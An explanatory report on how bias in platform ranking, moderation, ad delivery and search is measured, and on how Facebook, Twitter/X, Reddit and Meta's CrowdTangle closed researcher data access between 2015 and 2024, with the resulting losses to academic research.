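# How platform data restrictions limit academic research into algorithmic bias, and what can replace lost access

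## What is bias in a platform's algorithms, and what data reveals it?

Algorithmic bias on an online platform is a systematic difference in how its automated systems treat groups of people, viewpoints or kinds of content, whether or not anyone intended it. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that Google's AdSense network was more likely to deliver ads about arrest records for Black names than for white ones. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) places this finding at the start of a long line of work on skewed advertising.

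Companies hold most of the evidence for or against such bias on their own servers. Outsiders once had fairly generous access to some of it. Facebook cut off most of that access in April 2018. Twitter (now X) and Reddit followed in 2023, and in 2024 Facebook's parent company, Meta, shut down CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts. How much this hampers research depends on what data a test for bias needs, which differs from one automated system to another.

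### Four places where bias can arise

Recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, get the most attention. *Lecture II* (2024), a philosophical treatment of how platforms distribute attention, divides recommendation into filtering, which narrows the available posts to a shortlist, and ranking, which puts the shortlist in order. Either step can disadvantage a group, and both rely on predictions of what the user will do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would retweet a post or linger on it for two minutes. A feed built this way can favour one political side because that side's posts draw more reactions, even if no engineer prefers that side.

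Content moderation systems decide which posts to remove, hide or label. They can err by removing harmless posts more often when they are from or about one group, or by leaving up more of the abuse aimed at one group. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit of five commercial moderation services, found both errors. The services often missed hate speech that avoided explicit identity terms, particularly about LGBTQIA+ people, and flagged too much of the explicit content about Black people, Jews, Muslims and LGBTQIA+ people. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found that AutoMod, the built-in filter on the streaming platform Twitch, flagged only 22% of hateful content at its strictest setting.

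Counting a filter's errors requires agreement about what should be removed, but people disagree. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared how different groups judged identical comments. The predicted probability of asking for removal was 0.39 among Asian participants, 0.35 among Black participants and 0.33 among Hispanic participants. Asian participants and women were among those who asked for more removal, yet neither group rated the comments as more toxic than others did. A filter that matched one group's judgments perfectly would therefore still look biased by another group's.

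An advertiser chooses whom an ad may reach, and the platform then picks which of those people see it. This second step, called ad delivery, can be biased even when the advertiser has tried to be fair. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues bought job ads on Facebook with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

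A search platform decides which results to return for a query and in what order. Bias could mean that the results favour one side, or that two people who type the same words get systematically different pages. Search pages also carry ads, and ad delivery can be biased there too. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally. Google delivered the ads disproportionately to users it had labelled male.

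### Five kinds of data

Public posts are the easiest data to get, and for years researchers mostly got them through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request data from a platform. A researcher's script sends a request in a fixed format, for instance for every public post by a named account since 1 March, along with a key that identifies the researcher. The platform's server checks the key and returns the posts, with the text, time and number of likes in separate labelled fields. The platform decides who gets a key, which requests are possible and how many each key holder may send. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics names two other routes to platform data in its 2025 *Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access*, a submission to the British communications regulator. Researchers can gather the data themselves, for example from users who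 donate their own, or scrape it, which means automatically collecting what a web page displays.

An API provides only a selection of a platform's data. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) counted 236 data fields that Instagram sent to the user's device for a single post and 100 that Meta's API made available to approved researchers.

A user's inventory is every post the platform could have shown them at a given moment. If a feed shows only posts from followed accounts, a researcher could in principle rebuild the inventory from the list of those accounts and their posts. Ranked feeds draw on a much larger pool. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Prama, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 20% of the posts in X's default For You feed come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from a pool that the platform assembles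 and outsiders never see.

Exposure data records what a platform showed a user, and in what order. A public view count is no substitute because it omits who saw the post and what else was on the screen. Researchers also define "showed" differently. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), a study conducted inside Twitter, counted a post as seen once half of it had stayed visible for half a second, while other researchers count anything that loads on the page.

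Data on users' age, gender, race or politics lets researchers compare groups, but it is often estimated. Meta takes gender from what users report but estimates race from surname and zip code. Google sorts users into male, female and unknown. Corpus and Koenecke point out that non-binary people and people with a small online footprint, which is associated with low income, are more likely to be classed as unknown, so an audit that drops this group misses some of the people it most ought to cover. Several academic audits have instead used public voter records, which are more reliable but not available everywhere.

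The platform's own labels and scores, such as a moderation filter's decision or the predicted chance that a user will click, are the hardest data to get. Meta's ad auction, for example, multiplies the advertiser's bid by an estimate of how likely the user is to act on the ad, then adds a score for the ad's quality. Meta's machine learning controls all three numbers, and the advertiser sees none of them (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*).

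| Where bias arises | Public posts | Inventory | Exposure data | Facts about users | Labels and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and recommendation | Needed, to classify content | Needed | Needed | Needed to compare kinds of user | Needed to explain a skew |
| Content moderation | Needed, including posts later removed | Only for hidden demotion | Only for hidden demotion | Needed: who wrote the post, or whom it concerns | Needed: the decisions themselves |
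| Ad delivery | The ads themselves | Needed, as the audience eligible to see the ad | Needed | Needed | Needed to explain a skew |
| Search | Needed, as the pages or items found | Needed, as all results matching the query | Needed, query by query | Needed if results vary by user | Needed to explain a skew |

A researcher who collects public posts after the moderation filter has run gets a sample that lacks the removed posts.

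### Measuring amplification

Amplification is how much more often ranking shows a kind of content than a stated baseline would. The usual measure is a ratio, and Twitter's in-house researchers used a close relative of it:

amplification ratio of group A = A's share of what the feed shows ÷ A's share of the baseline

Suppose the accounts a user follows post 1,000 items in a day, 400 from group A and 600 from group B. The user's feed shows 100 items, 55 from A and 45 from B. Dividing each group's share of the feed by its share of the 1,000 items gives 0.55 / 0.40 = 1.375 for A and 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 for B. The feed contains 37.5% more items from A and 25% fewer from B than a proportional sample of the 1,000 would.

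Calculating either ratio requires both records. A researcher who has the exposure record but not the inventory knows only that 55 of the 100 items shown came from A. If A wrote 55% of the available items, its ratio is 1; if A wrote 70%, its ratio is 0.79, and the feed underrepresents A. A researcher who has only the inventory knows that A wrote 40% of the available items, but A's ratio could be anywhere from 0 to 2.5.

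Even with both records, the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose the user follows 50 accounts, 30 from A and 20 from B, and B's accounts post more often. If every followed account should get an equal share of the feed, A's baseline is 0.60 and B's is 0.40. A's ratio then falls to 0.55 / 0.60 = 0.92 and B's rises to 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.125, so the same feed now favours B.

The choice of baseline also affects results for real feeds. In January 2025, Prama and colleagues ran two test accounts on X that followed 64 German politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. They compared each party's share of the politicians' posts in the For You feed with its share of everything that 436 German politicians posted. The far-right AfD had 37.9% of the politicians' posts in the feed and 15.2% of all their posts, a ratio of 2.5. The Social Democrats (SPD) had 1% and 12.5%, a ratio of 0.08. The small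 left-wing populist party BSW appears the most amplified, with 10.6% and 1.4%, a ratio of 7.6. But seven of the 64 followed politicians, or 10.9%, belonged to BSW. Measured against an equal share for each followed account, BSW's ratio falls to 0.97, so it no longer appears amplified, while the AfD's rises to 3.0.

Researchers often use a reverse-chronological feed (newest posts first) as the baseline because it seems to involve no algorithm. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, argue that it is not neutral, because it favours accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. They add that on services such as Spotify or YouTube, a list of every new item would be useless. They also consider a textbook recommendation algorithm and an earlier version of the platform's own, and find neither an obviously impartial choice. *The Role of Follow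 Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) supports their argument with evidence from Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections, reporting that both the chronological and the ranked feed differed in average partisanship from the accounts a user followed.

The algorithm also changes the baseline against which researchers measure it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned US users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023; 4,965 people completed the study. In a subsample whose feeds they captured, conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, a ratio of about 1.17. But people who had moved from the chronological to the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative accounts. By the end, their chronological feeds held 60%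 more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed, though the estimate is imprecise (9.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5). Researchers who compared the two feeds at that point would mistake part of the algorithm's effect for the users' own choices.

Ratios also give little indication of absolute size. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two feeds on X in November 2024. Toxic posts were 39.2% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and political posts were 14.2% more common. But toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and political posts 38%, so the ranked feed had about one and a half more toxic posts per hundred and over five more political posts.

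Whether an ad's delivery looks biased can depend on whether views or people are counted. In 2022, to settle a US government case over housing ads, Meta agreed to keep the mix of people who see an ad close to the mix of people eligible to see it. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad views that the eligible audience received from any advertiser in the previous 30 days, and its delivery ratio is its share of the views of this one ad. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, and the ad's views go 0.4 to men and 0.6 to women, the gap is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men. Imana and colleagues object that this counts views rather than people, so Meta could close the gap by showing the ad repeatedly to the same few men.

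### Skewed feeds and biased algorithms

A feed can be lopsided because of whom users follow or because some groups post far more than others, so a lopsided feed alone doesn't prove that the algorithm caused the imbalance. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other sites. Before those studies, Milli and colleagues recall, many people believed that YouTube's recommendations drew viewers to such channels. Many studies also find that emotional posts get more engagement, but this may be because the algorithm promoted them or because people chose to follow accounts that write that way.

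The effect of an algorithm is the difference between what users saw and what the same users would have seen under another rule. Researchers can observe only the first directly, so they have to construct the second. Gauthier and colleagues did this by randomly assigning users to feeds, which makes the groups alike on average in everything except the feed. Researchers can also capture both feeds for one user at the same moment. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which used real users' feeds from before Twitter became X, calls these "counterfactual feeds" and reports that Elon Musk's account got disproportionately more exposure in the ranked version. Milli and colleagues captured both feeds for 806 Twitter users in February 2023, taking the ranked timeline from each volunteer's browser and the chronological one from Twitter's API. The ranked timeline showed more partisan and more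 hostile political posts.

That comparison doesn't show whether the algorithm was just giving people what they wanted, because users can't tell Twitter to show them a friend's jokes but not the friend's political posts. So Milli and colleagues also asked the volunteers which posts they wanted to see and built a third timeline from the answers. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked one, and the volunteers did not prefer the political posts that Twitter's algorithm picked. The third timeline was an exploratory addition to the study, and it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

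Ad researchers can run cleaner experiments because they control the ad. Ali and colleagues kept the target audience fixed and changed one thing at a time. When they changed only the budget, the share of men among the people who saw the ad fell from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. This suggests a market effect, in which other advertisers bid more for women and ads with small budgets lose those auctions. They then made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently depending on the hidden image. Viewers could not have been reacting to the images, so the skew must have come from Facebook's automated analysis of them. Both effects count as bias under the definition used here, but a remedy for one would not fix the other.

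Feeds also make it hard to separate who a user is from how that user behaves. If women and men see different posts, the platform may be responding to gender or to different clicking habits. Morosini and colleagues addressed this by running sets of automated accounts that followed the same instructions but whose profiles differed in age, gender or location. Any remaining difference between their feeds is then the platform's response to the profile.

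The German study had no such control, so the researchers tried to compensate with statistics. AfD posts attract more likes, which could explain their prominence. After adjusting for views, likes, reposts and replies, the researchers still found that posts from the AfD, BSW and the Bavarian conservative party CSU appeared more often than expected, while those from the SPD and the Greens did not. Yet the model explained only about 7% of the variation in how often a post appeared, and party membership accounted for about one percentage point of that. The feeds also came from two nearly identical accounts, so they reflect roughly one user's experience. The study is therefore good evidence of a skew but weak evidence of its cause. Prama and colleagues write that a better model would need the feed algorithm's code and the data that goes into it. X had last released the code in 2023, without the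 data.

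## What access did platforms close, and why?

Platforms built their APIs for software developers. Twitter opened its API in 2006 and Facebook opened its platform to outside apps in 2007, and academics mostly used the same channels as everyone else. In *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, an April 2018 open letter with dozens of co-signatories, the media scholar Bruns (2018) complained that most platforms still offered the same API to consumer apps, data analytics companies and universities.

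### Friends' data, until 2015

Until 2015, Facebook apps could collect data about the friends of users who installed them. Bastos and Walker (2018) report in *Facebook's data lockdown is a disaster for academic researchers* that Bernhard Rieder, a University of Amsterdam academic who wrote software for extracting Facebook data, warned in 2013 about how much data outsiders could collect this way.

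Facebook announced the end of this arrangement on 30 April 2014. Spehar (2014), in *The New Facebook Login and Graph API 2.0*, explained for the company that people were often surprised when a friend shared their information with an app. New apps had to comply at once, and existing ones had a year. Cross (2015), in *What to Expect on April 30*, told developers that at the deadline, permissions such as the one for friends' photos would disappear and Facebook would have to approve most others. Each app would also identify its new users by an ID valid only for that app, which made it harder for separate research teams to match their records.

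Of all the closures, Facebook's restriction on access to friends' data fits the privacy explanation best, since the friends had not agreed to share it. But Facebook didn't apply the restriction evenly. Privacy International (2018) recorded reports, from inside sources and court documents, that the company kept a whitelist of firms with customised access to friends' data after 2015. In its *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018), Facebook said that these extensions of access were short and kept apps working while developers updated them, and that it had never sold people's data. The historian Clavert (2024), however, says Facebook began restricting access for commercial purposes in 2015, the same year that LinkedIn restricted its API.

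### Facebook's lockdown, 2018

The next round of closures followed a scandal over data that an app had taken under the old rules. About 270,000 people downloaded a personality quiz by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology academic at the University of Cambridge, and agreed to share details such as their city and the things they had liked. The app also took more limited information about friends whose settings allowed it. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook found out in 2015, removed the app and made everyone involved certify that they had destroyed the data. On 16 March 2018, Grewal (2018) announced in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* that Facebook had received reports that some of the data survived. Schroepfer (2018) put the number of people affected at up to 87 million in *An Update on Our Plans to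 Restrict Data Access on Facebook*.

Nearly three years earlier, Facebook had already closed the channel that gave Kogan those friends' profiles. It had also begun to restrict outsiders' access to data about public discussion before the scandal broke. Facebook's *Version 2.11* (2017), a changelog for developers dated 7 November, gave 90 days' notice of a new limit on Pages, the public profiles of organisations and public figures. Anyone without a Page's own access token would stop receiving information about the users who posted or commented there. Franklin1, a user of a Microsoft forum, posted Facebook's message dating the change to 5 February 2018 and complained that it had ruined all their reports. From then on, a researcher reading 50 comments under a newspaper's post could not tell whether one person or 50 had written them. Facebook's *Version 2.12* (2018), dated 30 January, gave similar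 notice that only an event's administrator would be able to retrieve its guest list, posts and comments.

Facebook's changes of 4 April 2018 went much further. Schroepfer, then its chief technology officer, listed them in his notice, and *API and Other Platform Product Changes* (Archibong, 2018) gave developers the technical details the same day.

| Channel | What an app could get before | What it could get afterwards |
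|---|---|---|
| Pages API | Posts and comments from any Page | The same, but only with Facebook's approval |
| Groups API | Posts, comments and the list of members, with permission from the group's administrator or, in some groups, a member | Posts and comments, with approval from both Facebook and an administrator; no member list, and no names unless the member agreed |
| Events API | Guest lists and posts on the event's wall | Neither |
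| Search API | Pages, groups, events and users that matched a search | None of these |
| Facebook Login | With the user's consent, political and religious views, education, news reading and more | Empty fields |
| Instagram Platform API | Instagram data | Nothing, as Facebook retired the API |

Apps that used the Events and Groups APIs lost access that day. Apps that used the Pages API could keep access if they applied for review within 90 days of reviews reopening. In July, Facebook restored Page search, but only for apps that had passed review (Facebook, 2018). Facebook had already planned to shut Instagram's API on 31 July, but Bruns notes in *After the ‘APIcalypse’* (2019) that it moved the date up to 4 April without warning.

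Losing the data in the login fields particularly hurt research on bias. Before April 2018, a volunteer could share their stated political views with a researcher's app in one click. Afterwards, the researcher had to ask for those views and find another way to link the answer to the volunteer's Facebook activity.

A week after the announcement, Bastos and Walker listed five research tools that the changes had made defunct: Netvizz, NodeXL, SocialMediaLab, fb_scrape_public and Rfacebook. All of them fetched data through Facebook's APIs, so a social scientist could collect the posts of a hundred Pages without writing a program. Researchers had also relied on the Events API for information about demonstrations. Netvizz, which Rieder had developed, failed the new review, and Facebook didn't clarify why. It kept running for a time in what Rieder called a "zombie existence", but he stepped back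 from maintaining it.

Some commercial developers, however, kept their access after Facebook announced the restrictions. In *Changes to Groups API Access*, Papamiltiadis (2019) disclosed that roughly 100 partners, most of which made tools for managing social media accounts or streaming video, might have kept access to group members' names and profile pictures. At least 11 had used that access in the 60 days before the November 2019 disclosure. Papamiltiadis wrote that the access had lasted longer than Facebook intended, and that the company had seen no evidence of abuse.

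### Twitter's opening and closure, 2018 to 2023

Twitter tightened its rules in 2018 too, though less drastically. From July, anyone who wanted an API key had to describe in detail how they would use the data and accept policies that restricted the study of political beliefs and of racial and religious topics, which are central to much research on bias. Texifter, a company that had sold historical tweets to academics, closed that September. Its chief executive told a reporter that Twitter would no longer license the data for academic purposes, only for business use.

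Twitter then reversed course on 26 January 2021, when *Enabling the future of academic research with the Twitter API* (Tornes, 2021) announced a free research tier for academics. The tier covered the full public archive back to 2006 and allowed 10 million tweets a month, 20 times the standard limit. Applicants had to be at least master's students at an academic institution, describe a specific project and promise not to use the data commercially. Twitter's staff reviewed each application by hand.

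Twitter's research tier lasted about half a year after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. On 2 February 2023 Twitter gave a week's notice that free access would end. It revised the plan on 8 February and postponed it on 17 February without giving a new date, according to a letter of complaint from three members of Congress (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2023). Twitter told developers by email that the $100 basic plan would replace the academic tier, according to Computing's *Twitter confirms*.

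*Appeal to Twitter* (Floridi, Morley and Juneja, 2023) sets out the final terms, which were due to begin on 29 April. For $100 a month, a researcher could read 10,000 tweets, a thousandth of what the academic tier had provided for free. The free plan let a program post 1,500 tweets a month but read none. An enterprise plan cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month. Twitter's developer account said the company was "looking at new ways" to serve academia.

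Some universities had also received the Decahose, a random tenth of all tweets, or roughly a billion a month according to an open letter from researchers that Nieman Lab reproduced. Access had been free or cost as little as $200 a month. 9to5Mac's *Delete Twitter data, or pay $42K/month, company tells academics* (2023) reported that in May 2023 Twitter told academics to delete the data they had already collected unless they took out the $42,000-a-month plan. Deleting the data would also prevent anyone from checking findings based on it.

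Prices have changed since, but free academic access hasn't returned. By April 2026, X had replaced its $200 and $5,000 monthly plans with pay-per-use pricing (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). The company lists hobbyists, commercial prototypes and small apps as the intended customers. X's published price for reading a post is half a cent, so the academic tier's old monthly allowance would now cost $50,000. Researchers couldn't buy that many posts on this plan, because X caps pay-per-use customers at 3 million posts a month.

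### Reddit and CrowdTangle, 2023 to 2024

Reddit had been unusually easy to study because Pushshift, an independent archive, copied the site's posts and comments and let researchers download them in bulk. In April 2023 Reddit announced that heavy users of its API would have to pay, and from July it charged them $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Small-scale use stayed free. Reddit also cut off Pushshift and later restored access only for the site's volunteer moderators. Researchers could still request recent posts from Reddit, but rebuilding several years of a large forum, including posts that users or moderators had since deleted, became much harder.

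CrowdTangle outlasted the others. It let approved users search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see how many likes, shares and comments each had received. In February 2023 Northeastern University described it as a free source of some data from public Facebook accounts, but Michigan Public (2023) reported that Meta was winding it down. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024 and directed researchers to its Meta Content Library, an interface for approved applicants. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) calls the environment after these closures "post-API".

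### Privacy and legal risk

The best argument for the companies is that an academic, Kogan, leaked the data. His app described itself as a research app, and he obtained the data through the ordinary channel for developers. Gary King and Nate Persily, who founded Facebook's later research partnership, Social Science One, wrote that the affair was "an academic scandal as well". Kogan objects that he built the app for Cambridge Analytica and not as a Cambridge scholar, and Bastos and Walker note that he worked through a separate company. If anything, this strengthens the companies' case, because Facebook could not tell from an app's API key which role he was acting in.

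Facebook also couldn't rely on promises, since Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had both certified that they destroyed the data. A second Cambridge app, myPersonality, had gathered profile information from about four million users, and Facebook banned it in August 2018 (Fortune, 2018). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded to reporters that an outside app for reading a group's posts was "not unreasonable". In remarks published by AdExchanger, he said Facebook had shut off this access because too many people could have seen other people's content. Since Facebook couldn't find every misuse, he wanted to make misuse harder.

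Facebook also faced legal danger. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated whether it had obtained proper consent from app users and their friends. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers any information about an identifiable person, took effect on 25 May 2018, seven weeks after the lockdown. Legal risk may well explain why Facebook decided in November 2017, months before the scandal, to withhold commenters' names, but this is an inference because Facebook gave no reason in the changelog.

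Privacy is a much weaker reason for restricting posts by newspapers, parties and politicians, who publish them for anyone to read. Facebook could have left the posts open and withheld only the commenters' names, as it had been doing since February. It also stopped giving app developers already aggregated and anonymised figures on their own users' age, gender and country.

To let researchers in while keeping abusers out, the 2018 open letter proposed a separate research API for scholars whose work an ethics board or data protection agency had approved. Twitter ran something similar from 2021 to 2023. Twitter's checks might not have stopped Kogan, who held a university post and could have described a plausible project. But he would have obtained public tweets, whereas Facebook gave him the profiles of people who had never heard of his app. His case is therefore a strong argument against giving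 any outsider private data about people who haven't agreed to it. It has little bearing on public posts, which are most of what researchers lost in April 2018.

### Revenue

Facebook withdrew the data in 2018 rather than start charging for it, so the evidence for a financial motive is indirect. The signatories of the open letter argued that locking out third parties made Facebook the main broker of analytics and advertising on its own platform. That is a plausible effect of the changes, but they offered no evidence that Facebook intended it.

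Twitter's motive is much clearer and appears to have been money. Musk said that a $100 monthly fee would "clean things up greatly" by deterring bots, Stokel-Walker (2023) reported in *Twitter’s API Crackdown Will Hit More Than Just Bots*. Yet Twitter's eventual free plan let programs post but not read, which suited small bots and was useless to researchers. Concern for users doesn't explain why Twitter told academics to delete their archives either, since they could have kept the same data by paying $42,000 a month. The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) linked the cut-off to Musk's attempts to make money from the service. Bruns recounts that Twitter had been moving this way for years, giving researchers and developers generous access while it needed publicity and withdrawing it once it could sell the data through resellers.

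Selling data for AI training is a newer motive, and it doesn't explain the restrictions of 2018. *In Critical Condition* (Scott and Seiling, 2025) argues that platforms learned how valuable human writing was from the rise of commercial language models, and responded by closing access or pricing it out of reach. Reddit is the clearest case. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in April 2023 that the company shouldn't give its data free to some of the world's largest companies. In the prospectus for its 2024 stock market listing, Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Researchers weren't the target, but Pushshift made Reddit's archive available to anyone, which made the data harder for Reddit to sell.

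*The post-API age of social media data access*, a history covering six platforms, treats access as permanently dependent on decisions that it traces to scandal, regulation and changes of leadership. Twitter's record supports that view. Within about two years, Twitter went from offering academics the most generous terms of any large platform to offering terms among the most expensive, and the main change was a new owner.

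### Avoiding scrutiny

Bruns's 2019 article, which calls the closures an "APIcalypse", makes the fullest case that the scandal served as a pretext. He argues that the changes were poorly designed if their purpose was to stop another Cambridge Analytica. A rogue company could still buy data from resellers or scrape it, which was harder for university researchers, who had less money and more to lose from breaking the rules. Facebook changed its most useful research channels overnight without consulting anyone. By stressing Kogan's university job, it also drew attention away from its own business, which depends on using personal data to target ads.

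Despite the word "pretext", Bruns doubts that Facebook had a long-term plan to discredit scholars, and thinks Kogan was simply a convenient scapegoat. He also expects that Facebook's staff disagreed among themselves, since its engineers could use outside research on abuse and its publicists had reason to fear it. Bruns had a stake in the outcome, since he openly writes as an activist for data access and had helped run a project that followed 3.7 million Australian Twitter accounts.

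The timeline partly supports him. Facebook was already limiting access to Pages, events and Instagram when the scandal broke, so the scandal can't have caused those decisions, though it did speed some of them up. But Facebook had been tightening its privacy rules since 2014, so the timeline would look much the same whether or not the company also wanted to avoid critics.

Cases in which privacy was barely at stake give better evidence of why platforms closed access. In early 2019 Facebook scrambled the code of its pages to disable a browser plugin from the news organisation ProPublica, which recorded the ads shown to people who had chosen to install it. Facebook said it needed to keep people's information safe. Facebook's CrowdTangle tool covered only public posts. In July 2021 *The New York Times* reported an internal fight over the tool, after journalists had used it to show that right-wing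 commentators drew more engagement on Facebook than mainstream news outlets did. Facebook replied, correctly, that engagement isn't reach, since a count of likes doesn't show how many people saw a post. It could have added view counts to CrowdTangle, but it closed the tool in 2024.

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had documented a rise in hate speech on the platform, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The lawsuit shows hostility to outside research, but it came after the API closure and doesn't prove that hostility motivated the closure. Revenue alone explains Twitter's pricing well enough.

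In *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse*, a March 2026 conference keynote in Frankfurt, Bruns (2026) still described the scandal as a "convenient excuse". He also criticised his own field, saying that the disruption had led many researchers to re-examine how and why they had used API data at all. He had already pointed out in 2019 that most Twitter research centred on hashtags and keywords because they were easy to collect, and Bastos and Walker observed in 2018 that Twitter was heavily overrepresented in social media research because it was comparatively open. The criticism is especially relevant to studies of ranking, because even the academic tier provided no exposure data.

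## What research was lost?

Twitter's closure of its academic tier in 2023 left the clearest record of damage, because researchers were surveyed about it within months. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group with more than 300 members that had campaigned against the closure, ran the survey at the request of Reuters. In mid-September 2023 it emailed the survey to its members and to academic mailing lists, such as those for specialists in political communication. Sheila Dang reported the results for Reuters in a story that The Japan Times (2023) printed on 7 November.

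The 167 academic and civil society researchers who replied reported 30 projects cancelled, 47 stalled and 27 moved to another platform. Another 47 were continuing, though some researchers expected trouble collecting fresh data. Most respondents gave the API changes as their reason for cancelling or pausing.

The survey shows that the closure harmed researchers, but not what share of the field was affected. Researchers whose projects had just collapsed had more reason to reply, and Dang doesn't say how many people received the email. Two members of one team could also have reported the same project. The survey also can't separate the effect of the price from that of legal fears, because X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July and 104 of the 167 respondents said they worried about legal action over their data or findings.

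The losses included tools that other researchers relied on. *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (Bruns, 2024) contains notes on a conference talk by the researcher Megan Brown about what appears to be the same survey. Many of the groups had been building software, dashboards or public datasets that they could no longer sustain. In CJR's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023), Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas at Austin, who helped run the survey, gave the example of Botometer. This widely known Indiana University program for detecting automated Twitter accounts stopped working without the API.

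Few of the affected projects tested an algorithm, as one would expect, since Twitter's API had never provided exposure data. Dang describes studies of hate speech, child safety, disinformation and influence operations linked to China. The hate speech studies come closest to research on bias, because they bear on whether Twitter's moderation protected some groups better than others.

### Counting papers

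For *RIP Twitter API* (2024), Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues searched eight databases for studies that used Twitter data. To check the search, they read at least 50 papers from each database's results and found that 80% to 97% were relevant. An updated version added another year, and the findings changed.

| | First version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2006–2023 | 2006–2024 |
| Studies found | 27,453 | 33,306 |
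| Change in 2023 | −13% | +0.6% |
| Change in 2024 | not covered | −13% |
| Citations | 1,303,142 | 610,738, after correcting an error |

The first version counted papers up to 12 December 2023. Databases take time to list new papers, which probably explains why a fall in 2023 became a slight rise in the later version. The 2024 figure could also rise. Still, a closure in mid-2023 should produce a flat year followed by a drop, because many papers published in 2023 would have used data collected earlier.

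The 13% fall also understates the change from earlier growth. From 2006 to 2022, the number of studies grew by a median of 25% a year. At that rate, 2024 would have had 56% more studies than 2022, but it had about 12% fewer, which is 44% below the trend. The 44% is an upper estimate because the median includes Twitter's early years, when small numbers made fast growth easy.

The search used the word "Twitter", so it would miss papers that call the platform only X. Such papers seem to be rare. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2026) found only seven from 2023 to 2026 at ICWSM, an annual academic conference on social media.

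### Moving to whatever is open

Saha and Chandrasekharan also counted platform mentions in the titles and abstracts of 2,139 ICWSM contributions. Twitter appeared in 45.7% of contributions from 2012 to 2016 and 24.8% from 2022 to 2026. Over the same periods, Reddit rose from 1.2% to 15.4%, and in 2026 it narrowly overtook Twitter. A mention doesn't prove that a study used the platform's data. Twitter's share had also already peaked by 2016, so the closure can't explain the whole decline.

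Survey respondents who planned to leave Twitter most often chose Reddit, followed by TikTok and YouTube. Lukito told CJR that the platforms respondents listed all had some form of API. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026) also turned to Reddit, after restrictions introduced since 2023 blocked all four of its attempts to access X. The attempts included a Google search limited to the site and a software library built for collecting tweets. Reddit returned relevant posts without requiring a login, so it became the study's only source.

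Some of this shift to other platforms was overdue. Three years before the paywall, Ozkula, Reilly and Hayes (2020) found in *Easy Data, Usual Suspects, Same Old Places?* that Twitter was already the most studied platform in research on digital activism. Bruns calls the shift "not entirely unwelcome", but adds that researchers are still mostly studying the platforms that let them in. Ease of access isn't the only factor, though. Bluesky offers developer APIs, yet only five ICWSM papers mentioned it from 2023 to 2026.

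Switching platforms harms research on algorithms more than research on people. A study of how doctoral students discuss their work can move to Reddit and lose only some breadth, but studying how Reddit ranks posts can't show how X ranks them. One survey respondent had been studying how people on X discuss rape, but moved the study elsewhere because of concerns about legal risk and the validity of data collected without the API. The relocated study can't show how X moderates such posts.

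### Findings that nobody can check

Twitter let researchers publish the ID numbers of the posts they studied, but not the text. Anyone who wanted to check a study had to fetch the posts from Twitter again, and could not recover deleted posts or posts from suspended accounts.

Küpfer's *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* (2024) tested how well this worked for political science. Of 50 papers in seven leading journals that analysed the content of tweets, 30 had shared neither IDs nor text, and 16 had shared IDs. On 17 May 2023, shortly before the academic tier ended, Küpfer could retrieve an average of 78% of the posts in the ordinary datasets but only 36% of those in datasets on sensitive subjects such as hate speech.

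Küpfer tried to repeat Kim's study of violent tweets around the 2020 US election. In November 2022, only 35,552 of the study's 215,923 tweets (16%) were still available. They differed from the original set in their words, hashtags and distribution over time. Twitter had removed over half of the original tweets by suspending the accounts that posted them. This is a particular problem for research on moderation, because the missing posts include those that moderators acted on.

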